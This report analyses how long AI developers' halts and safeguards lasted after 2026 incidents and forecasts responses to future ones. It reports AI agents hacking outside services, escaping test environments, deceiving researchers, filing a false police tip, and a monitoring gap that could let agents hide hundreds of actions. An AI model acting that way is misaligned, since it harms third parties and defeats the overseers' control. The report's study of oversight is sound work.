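| OpenAI: second training halt | 20 to 25 September | Ended on 1 October, after 6 to 11 days | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Gap closed and further tests |
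| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra held back | 28 September | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 released in November | One release | None |
| OpenAI: no internet access in training | By 1 October | Censored on 23 October | Frontier models | OpenAI's own judgement of its safeguards |
| Anthropic: hacking tests stopped | After the incidents | Ended by 31 August | Unreleased models | New monitoring and isolation; outside testers adopt new practices |
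| Anthropic: higher-risk training stopped | After the incidents | Mostly ended after several weeks; rest censored on 31 August | Some reinforcement learning environments | Review by hand or better monitoring |
| Anthropic: pretraining delayed | November | Censored on 30 November; planned until January | Next frontier model | Anthropic's own standard for security and alignment |

The halts with known end dates all ended within about a month. The halts most likely to have lasted longer have no known end date, so the known dates may make halts look shorter than they were. OpenAI's largest run may have resumed in late August or stayed on hold for months, and some of Anthropic's high-risk environments may never have reopened.

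OpenAI's two training halts covered at most 25 of the 73 days between the discovery of the July attack and the restart on 1 October. For the rest of that time, OpenAI could train its newest models, but under tighter restrictions that may have slowed training. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't say how long the delays were.

The companies ended the halts after putting new safeguards in place, so impatience alone is a less likely explanation. But they decided for themselves whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI decided in August that its safeguards were, and the September incident proved it wrong within weeks. A longer first halt might have given it time to find the remaining gaps, but only if it had looked in the right place.

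### What outlasted the halts

OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access, which is its clearest continuing restriction. After July, it reduced its training systems' internet connections but kept a few for purposes such as logging, and its later tests found weaknesses in nearly all of those. OpenAI will maintain the ban until it considers its safeguards sufficient, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese report on the October announcement.

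The ban is an internal rule, so how long it lasts may depend on how hard it is for OpenAI to maintain. Most of the engineering work comes at the start, as it did with Google's BeyondCorp, and keeping an isolated system running may then take fairly little effort. But the ban could become harder to maintain if models learn some tasks much better on live websites, especially if a competitor allows training on them.

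OpenAI also made pausing a routine procedure. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It could cause many short pauses that outsiders never hear about, so fewer announced pauses would not necessarily mean that caution had faded.

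Anthropic built software that blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked the organizations that run hacking tests on its unreleased models to use sealed environments by default and to check them before every test. Anthropic later added tests for the kind of behaviour in the incidents, because its earlier pre-release checks had not revealed it. These tests take little effort to repeat with each new model, so they should be among the easier measures to keep.

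These protections may not work well. In October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to Reuters, OpenAI told the two organizations that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

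OpenAI also became more open about incidents, though outsiders forced some of the change. In early September, it admitted that it had not disclosed an earlier episode, which independent researchers had just made public. It promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It published a technical report on the 20 September incident within five days of it. By late October, it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

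Disclosure is easy to abandon quietly, because outsiders don't know which incidents a company has left out. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover these events. Kahn also reports that an outside research firm found signs of another possible incident the same weekend as the September incident, and that OpenAI didn't respond to questions about it.

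Changes in staff are harder to interpret. In November, Amodei announced that more than 100 technical employees would move from work on model capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If they return to their old teams after January, the move will have been brief, like the reassignments in the spring. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI lost several senior safety staff around the time of its first halt, including its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. OpenAI had a new head of safety systems by late September.

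### Quick resumption or growing caution?

Some evidence supports the view that the companies quickly returned to normal. OpenAI released Astra about six weeks after it discovered the attack, and Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August. When OpenAI restricted one model, it gave most of that model's computing power to others. Mills and Sabin summed up the two companies' position on 1 September as "neither is stopping".

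Others think the companies grew more cautious over four months. OpenAI first paused one stage of training, then stopped internal use of its most capable models, cancelled a release and cut training off from the internet. Anthropic first halted selected environments, then delayed its next model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the first pause as a positive sign. According to Axios, she argued that pacing means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. By that standard, a short pause can be enough if the company has done the necessary work.

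Both accounts fit the record because they describe different kinds of measure. The training halts ended quickly, while some internal rules grew stricter. The second account is more informative about lasting change, since companies intend halts to end, but it has three problems.

New incidents continued to give the companies reasons for caution. OpenAI disclosed more cases in August and September, and its second halt followed a new failure. As with T-Mobile's repeated breaches, nobody can tell how quickly the response to the July attack would have faded without further incidents.

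The models also became more capable during those months. If a new model is better at breaking out of its environment, a company needs stronger safeguards just to keep the risk the same. OpenAI's restrictions of 7 August, for example, followed new evidence about Astra's abilities. A company can therefore add precautions because the danger has grown, without becoming more willing to give up speed for safety.

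Anthropic's November delay may not belong in the same sequence. Amodei said that no incident had caused it, and Anthropic had taken costly precautions in the spring, before the July incidents became public. The delay could be a continuation of that approach. The summer's events could also have changed the company enough for it to slow down without a new incident, as the permanent-change view would predict.

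Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not visibly punish the company for the delay. But share prices move for many reasons, and a single day's rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a second or third extension.

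## Whether competition and rapid progress shorten caution in AI

Investors may accept a six-week delay, but rivals can keep training models during it. Few companies in the older cases had to worry about this as much as AI developers do. Nuclear operators compete little, so one that shuts a reactor for repairs is unlikely to lose customers to an operator with a newer one. Microsoft had no close rival in PC operating systems when it stopped Windows development in 2002. Cruise is a better comparison because Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise's cars were off the road.

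The older cases should still be a fair guide to measures that take little effort, since competition gives a company no reason to drop a rule that doesn't slow it down. They are a worse guide to halts, which should be shorter in AI than at Uber or Boeing because each week of delay sets a company back further in a fast-moving field.

### The race to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model to work out how much safety competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI.

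Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" e is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

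Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

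s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 1, all capabilities known | 67% | 83% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. Knowing where rivals stand also raises the risk, because a leading team that knows the size of its lead can work out how much safety it can maintain and still win. With enmity 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead of its nearest rival chooses a safety level of only 0.2. The version in which teams know their positions is the closest to AI today, since companies can see roughly where they stand from public benchmarks.

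The formulas give the level of safety teams end up with, but not how long they take to reach it. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others. If that is right, caution after an incident should decline in small steps, unless the incident also changes the incentives.

The race model makes harsh assumptions. It has only one race and one winner, whereas real AI companies can come second and still earn billions. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, though in practice some also improve the product. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its instructions and tried to deceive researchers, and customers would not have wanted a system that did those things either. The race model also leaves out moderate incidents, which can warn companies while there is still time to change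 course.

### Revenue, shareholders and close rivals

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. The company is therefore counting on rapid growth, which a long halt would put at risk.

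A short halt is much less threatening because the company keeps selling its existing models. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, even though it disclosed its own incidents in July. Growth was about 144% in the previous quarter, but nothing links the slowdown to the incidents.

By 20 November, Anthropic had also sold shares to the public, in an offering that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls "blockbuster". These shareholders can't easily force the company to hurry. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a trust elects most of the board, and that a company held by the founders has just over half of the votes on almost everything else. But public shareholders can sell, and a lower share price would make it more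 expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

The leading AI companies have close rivals. In November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) rated the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly equal. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated that the best model anyone can download, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the leaders. A company that paused development for three months could therefore lose its lead over a free model.

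Anthropic also guards its research methods closely. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In the race model, less information about capabilities means less risk. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can undermine the trust companies need to reach agreements, and it makes a company's conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

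### How much progress a delay costs

METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model can complete it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a company delays for d months, a rival that continues at this rate multiplies its models' time horizon by 2^(d/3.6).

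| Delay | Doublings missed | Rival's time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (longest estimate for OpenAI's second halt) | 0.10 | 1.07 |
| 2 weeks (OpenAI's first halt) | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's minimum pretraining delay) | 0.38 | 1.30 |
| 9 months (Uber's self-driving halt) | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 20 months (US grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX) | 5.6 | 47 |

The best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's harder tasks. If that doubles about every four months, a rival at that level would reach about 29 and a half hours during a two-week halt and about 35 hours during a six-week halt. The company that stopped could make up either gap with one good idea. A nine-month halt would leave it far behind, which may be why no AI developer is known to have tried one.

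The doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

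A doubling of an AI system's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so this is a smaller problem for today's models.

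Progress on test tasks may also overstate progress in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, though the company's training halts fell within those months. If Naam is right, a company that delays loses less useful ability than the table implies.

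The table also assumes that a halt stops all of a company's progress, but neither OpenAI's halt nor Anthropic's did. Researchers can prepare the next training run while they wait, and OpenAI reassigned most of Astra's computing power to other models in August.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. If models help to build their successors, delaying one model also delays the research it would have done.

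Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. This sets Anthropic back by at most about an eighth of a doubling per model. Because the wait recurs with each such model, the rule will be a useful test of whether a company keeps a delay that no outsider requires.

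### Pressure to stay careful

Competition is less likely to shorten caution if rivals slow down too. OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted training in August, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have if it had acted alone. There is no evidence that they coordinated, and other developers may not have slowed down. Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

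Many employees wanted the whole industry to slow down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Of the signatures, 394 came from OpenAI employees, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

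The employees' request fits the race model, in which a team that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals, while an agreement lets all the teams be safer. The request also gives managers a reason not to resume too quickly, because they need these employees to build their models. But an employee risks much less by signing a letter than by refusing to work on a training run.

Executives made similar appeals. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, the Associated Press described the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow development until safety measures could catch up. The executives' appeals are weaker evidence than the halts, because a company can call for an industry-wide slowdown without slowing down itself.

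AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

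These polls measure what people think about AI when asked, not how much attention they usually pay to it. Under Downs's issue-attention cycle, people can stay worried about a problem long after they stop following it. A single poll also can't show whether the summer's incidents increased the concern or how quickly it will fade. Companies are likely to feel more pressure if worried people change how they vote or what they buy, and Anthropic's sales gave little sign of a change in buying.

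### Does repetition sustain concern or dull it?

A series of incidents can keep a subject in the news longer than any one of them would. Three months after the attack on Hugging Face, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing "a slew of cybersecurity incidents". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and keep its pause in place until there was independent oversight. Although the incidents still held the lawmakers' attention, OpenAI had already resumed training on 1 October.

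OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence that repeated incidents kept it cautious, because its second halt was wider than its first even though the second incident was milder. If its staff had become used to such incidents, we would expect a weaker response the second time.

The main reason to expect the opposite is that NASA's engineers came to treat foam strikes as routine. That took many flights over many years, so two halts in one summer and autumn can't rule out a similar change at an AI company. OpenAI's rule for pausing after an alert could speed up that change. If most alerts turn out to be false alarms, staff may get used to dismissing them within the 30 minutes allowed.

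Repetition can also make outsiders sceptical. In an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender argue that the hacking incidents were failures of ordinary security, and that talk of "runaway" models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. Readers who agree may pay less attention to the next warning about rogue AI, but they may also demand more of the companies, because companies can fix poor security.

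How long caution lasts probably depends more on whether an incident hurts someone outside the company than on how many incidents there have been. The foam strikes before the Columbia disaster harmed nobody, and few people outside NASA had reason to complain about them. Hugging Face and the owners of other affected systems have their own reasons to object, and they don't depend on OpenAI to remember what happened. Repeated incidents that stay inside a company's test systems are much more likely to become routine.

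### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also keep a company careful by objecting when it relaxes. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently.

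OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish the details, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

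The researchers gave a different account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI's stated reason was the way he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that the company's reason was access to an executive's email. OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting, and Wang had asked the IT department to remove it. After opening a sensitive message by accident, Wang reported it within minutes.
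- Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor. They write that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while they worked on it. If so, a manager and a researcher could honestly disagree about what the rules allowed, and both sides could be partly right. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the evidence.

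The dismissals could weaken caution even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Colleagues who don't know which action led to the dismissals may avoid outside evaluators altogether. The three researchers say this fear is already spreading, but they had left the company by then, and nobody has measured it. The open letter is not evidence either way, because employees signed it in July.

On 12 September, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and the researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to limit it. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers' more specific worry about access is easier to check, because METR can say publicly whether it still has what was promised.

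## A forecast for the next moderate AI agent incident

If an AI agent causes another incident in 2027, its developer will face much the same commercial pressure as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, though it may have better safeguards. Past halts and rules are a starting point for estimating how long the developer would stay cautious.

Suppose an agent in training at a leading developer breaks into another company's systems and copies some private data. The victim recovers within weeks, and nobody dies. This resembles the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models also hacked four other services that the company didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Suppose too that no new AI law is in force, so California's SB 53 still applies, but Congress hasn't passed legislation like the kind Amodei outlined in November, which includes limits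 on how fast AI can improve itself.

A full training halt here means the developer stops all training of its most capable models, including pretraining. The developer can still sell finished models and train smaller ones. A safeguard survives if the developer still applies it or has replaced it with something at least as strong.

### A survival curve for eleven halts

The most relevant cases are halts that companies chose to begin, seven from before 2026 and four from 2026. Cruise accounts for two of them because it resumed tests with safety drivers but never reopened the paid rides it had voluntarily stopped outside California. This group excludes the groundings of Boeing's planes, which a regulator ordered, and Anthropic's pretraining delay, which no incident caused.

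The table shows Kaplan–Meier estimates for these halts. Each row's share is the previous row's share multiplied by (1 − d/n), where d is the number of halts that end at that row's time and n is the number still under observation just before it.

| Time | What happened | d | n | Share still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | OpenAI's second halt ended | 1 | 11 | 10/11 = 91% |
| 14 days | OpenAI's first halt ended | 1 | 10 | 91% × 9/10 = 82% |
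| 19 days | Microsoft doubled Bing's limit | 1 | 9 | 82% × 8/9 = 73% |
| 29 days | Last known status of OpenAI's largest run | 0 | 8 | 73% |
| 30 days | Anthropic had resumed most higher-risk training | 1 | 7 | 73% × 6/7 = 62% |
| 2 months | Windows development resumed | 1 | 6 | 62% × 5/6 = 52% |
| 3 months | Zoom's freeze ended | 1 | 5 | 52% × 4/5 = 42% |
| 6 months | Cruise's tests and Gemini's images of people returned | 2 | 4 | 42% × 2/4 = 21% |
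| 9 months | Uber's tests resumed | 1 | 2 | 21% × 1/2 = 10% |
| 13½ months | GM abandoned Cruise's taxis | 0 | 1 | 10% |

The half-life is three months. Uncertainty about some of the dates hardly affects the curve. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives 11 days for OpenAI's second halt, but the share still in force after two weeks would be the same if the halt had lasted only six days. The 30-day figure for Anthropic is an upper limit, and using three weeks instead would change the later figures by about one percentage point.

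The end of the curve is much less reliable, because the 10% still in force after a year comes entirely from Cruise's paid rides. The whole curve is probably too high as well, since short halts rarely make the news.

### Three adjustments for AI

The size of each adjustment below is a judgement, so a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the multiplication.

Competition will probably shorten halts. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

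The longer the halt, the larger this adjustment should be:

- **Two weeks:** multiply by 0.6. This lowers 82% to 49%, close to the 50% that the four pauses of 2026 give on their own.
- **Three months:** multiply by 0.3. A company could lose its lead in that time, and no 2026 halt with a known end lasted much longer than a month.
- **One year:** multiply by 0.1. At the recent pace, a rival's time horizon would grow about tenfold.

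Larger cuts would risk counting competition twice, because the 2026 pauses are already part of the curve.

Support for slower AI development should lengthen halts a little. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. OpenAI also expects further pauses, according to Condon. Together, these justify raising the estimates by a quarter. A larger increase would be hard to defend because companies can slow down without stopping, and a developer that has already isolated its training systems may have less to rebuild after the next incident.

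The last adjustment is for scope, because a developer may halt only part of its training or none of it. The four main responses to agent incidents in 2026 varied in scope. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some reinforcement learning in the summer, and OpenAI's September halt was wider. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had given Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted visa forms on a government website. It responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), and is not known to have stopped training.

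The September halt is the only one that may have been full. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies to training as well as inference, pretraining could have continued, because a model learning from stored text uses no tools. Counting September as a full halt gives a rate of one in four.

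| Step | Over two weeks | Over three months | Over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival curve | 82% | 42% | 10% |
| Competition (× 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) | 49% | 12% | 1.0% |
| Support for a slower pace (× 1.25) | 61% | 16% | 1.3% |
| Chance of a full halt (× 0.25) | 15% | 4% | 0.3% |

A partial halt is much more likely. Three of the four responses included at least a partial halt, so using 75% in the last step gives a 46% chance of one lasting over two weeks and a 12% chance of one lasting over three months.

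### Counting the 2026 pauses differently

The four pauses of 2026 are not independent. They came from two companies within about three months, and Anthropic checked its records because of OpenAI's disclosure. An analyst could reasonably leave them out or count them as a single case of 14 days, the median of the three known lengths. The table shows the result from the survival curve and then the estimate after the same adjustments.

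| How the 2026 pauses are counted | Half-life | Over two weeks | Over three months | Over one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cases | 3 months | 82%, then 15% | 42%, then 4% | 10%, then 0.3% |
| One case | 3 months | 88%, then 16% | 50%, then 5% | 13%, then 0.4% |
| Excluded | 6 months | 100%, then 19% | 57%, then 5% | 14%, then 0.4% |

Leaving out the pauses doubles the half-life but hardly changes the final estimates, which depend more on the adjustments than on the sample. The chance of a full halt matters most. Every estimate would double if that chance were one in two and halve if it were one in eight.

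The last row also understates how much the pauses matter, because they helped set the adjustment for competition and the chance of a full halt. Someone making this forecast in June 2026 would have had to guess both.

### How long added safeguards would last

Internal rules need their own curve, because companies don't usually intend them to end. Twelve of the rules and programmes that companies adopted have usable dates:

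- **Ended within three years:** Microsoft's security question in employee reviews (15 months), the three bans on Trump (22, 25 and 26 months), and Twitter's COVID-19 rule and YouTube's election-fraud rule (about 30 months each).
- **Partly reversed after 35 months:** Meta's withdrawal from face recognition.
- **Ended later:** Google's weapons pledge and Facebook's US fact-checking.
- **Censored:** Amazon's police ban at 11 months, and Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle and Google's BeyondCorp after more than 15 years each.

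Amazon's ban drops out of the data before the first reversal, which leaves 11 rules. All 11 were still in force after one year. After three years, five (45%) were still in force, or four (36%) if Meta's partial return counts as a reversal. The curve is therefore at 100% after one year and roughly 40% after three.

Three adjustments seem reasonable for safeguards that an AI developer adds after an incident. Outsiders often miss it when a company quietly stops applying a new rule, so the estimates should fall by 15 percentage points at one year and 5 at three. Many of the 2026 safeguards are part of computer systems, like BeyondCorp, and are harder to remove than a content rule, so the three-year estimate should rise by 15 points. Competition and rapid technical change lower the estimates by 5 points at one year and 10 at three, because a safeguard may slow a company down or stop working on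 newer models. The adjusted estimates are 80% at one year and 40% at three.

Safeguards vary widely around these averages. A block on internet access built into the training system might have a 55% chance of lasting three years, while a manual review that delays every training run might have a 25% chance. OpenAI's monitoring falls in between. It uses a lot of computing power, which gives the company a reason to cut it back. Replacing it with a system that caught as much using less computing power would count as survival.

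External obligations usually last longer, at least formally. Facebook's and Twitter's first FTC orders, the orders that replaced them and Zoom's order all stayed in force for more than three years. But the government alleged that Facebook broke its first order after about four months and Twitter after 26. Those two cases are well known because of the alleged violations, so they exaggerate how often companies break such orders. A fair guess is that a company would still be following an external obligation after one year in 90% of cases and after three years in 70%. These estimates apply only if the company is under such an obligation, which, without a new law, would have to come from an existing law, a settlement, a court or an insurer.

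| Outcome after a moderate incident in 2027 | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Full training halt of over two weeks | 15% | 7–30% |
| Full training halt of over three months | 4% | 1–10% |
| Full training halt of over one year | 0.3% | 0.1–2% |
| Added internal safeguard still applied after one year | 80% | 65–90% |
| Added internal safeguard still applied after three years | 40% | 25–60% |
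| New external obligation still applied after one year | 90% | 75–97% |
| New external obligation still applied after three years | 70% | 50–85% |

The ranges are judgements too. With so few related cases, a formal confidence interval would look more precise than the evidence allows.

### Published forecasts of AI pauses

Prediction markets and forecasting sites have run questions on whether AI companies will pause, but the questions below don't cover how long a pause would last. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) covered a pause before 2026, for safety reasons, in all training runs above a certain size. Its 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%. By about October 2025, the forecast on Metaculus had fallen to 0.1%, with 129 forecasters.

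Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, copied the question as *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, and bettors at one point gave it a 12% chance. An early 2025 copy of that page also listed a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause its research on AI capabilities before 2027.

Kalshi, where people bet real money, set a much easier condition. Its contract covers a pause for safety reasons by xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind in any AI research, including developing or training a model. In June 2026, traders gave this a 13% chance before 2027, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. OpenAI's first halt, a few weeks later, seems to meet the condition. Events with a 13% chance happen about one time in eight, so this doesn't prove that the traders were careless.

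After the summer's halts, traders thought pauses were much more likely. On 10 October, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). It is unclear how that market resolved.

Forecasters on Metaculus also considered joint action unlikely. They gave a 10% chance that at least three leading developers would jointly commit to limiting their AI's capabilities before 2026, and the question later resolved as "No".

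None of these forecasts is conditional on an incident, so they can't be compared directly with the estimates above. But they do show why scope needs its own adjustment, since a pause in one model's training would meet Kalshi's condition but not Metaculus's.

### Dates that would test the forecast

The first test comes in January 2027, when Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model. Because no incident caused the delay, the result will mainly show how long a leading developer will delay voluntarily. A January start would fit the forecast. If pretraining hasn't begun by 1 March, the delay will have lasted more than three months even counting from the 30 November announcement, and the estimates for three-month halts should rise. Another sign will be whether the technical employees who moved to alignment and other safety work return to the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference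 teams that Rojas lists.

| Date | What to check | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | Start of Anthropic's pretraining | No start by 1 March |
| 18 August 2027 | OpenAI's isolation of untrusted code, its monitoring of training with tools, and its 30-minute rule for alerts | Most of them gone or clearly weaker |
| 1 October 2027 | OpenAI's ban on internet access in frontier training | Ban lifted without an equally strong replacement |
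| 10 October 2027 | Anthropic's internal evaluations kept off the live internet | Live access restored without an equally strong replacement |
| 31 December 2027 | Halts after any moderate incidents that year | Two or more full halts of over three months |
| August to October 2029 | The same five safeguards | All five still applied, or none |

If the forecast is right, about four of these five safeguards should still be in force after one year, and about two after three years. If each safeguard had an independent 80% chance of lasting a year, the chance that two or fewer would survive that year would be about 6%. The real chance is higher, because OpenAI controls four of the five and could drop several at once.

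A single full halt would be a weak test of this forecast, because if there were four moderate incidents in 2027, each with a 15% chance of leading to a full halt of over two weeks, the chance of at least one such halt would be 48%. Two full halts of over three months would be much more surprising, with a chance of less than 1%.

Another possible test concerns the whole industry. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question about whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ computational operations before 1 June 2027. If someone does, at least one developer will have kept scaling up after the 2026 incidents. If no one does, the reason could be caution, a shortage of chips, or ways to improve models with less computation.

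## What would make an AI slowdown last

According to the forecast, an internal safeguard has about a 40% chance of lasting three years, largely because the company that adopts it can also drop it. To judge whether another arrangement would last longer, we can ask who can end it, what they would lose by ending it, and who would notice. Anthropic's pretraining delay does poorly on all three counts. Anthropic can end it whenever it likes, would gain ground on its rivals by doing so, and could start training weeks before outsiders found out.

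On 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic announced that delay, its chief executive and the leaders of OpenAI each proposed rules for the whole industry.

### Anthropic's proposed speed limit

Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of frontier development. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would run mandatory tests, ABC News reported. The law would also block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

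Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for in-house AI research. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Unlike a halt, this wait starts again with each new model, so it doesn't depend on anyone remembering an incident. But it may not delay progress by much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei had written about in September. The effect is small because researchers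 keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Congress would have to repeal a waiting period required by law, whereas Anthropic can drop its own at any time. A company could easily break either kind in secret, because outsiders can't see which model its researchers are using.

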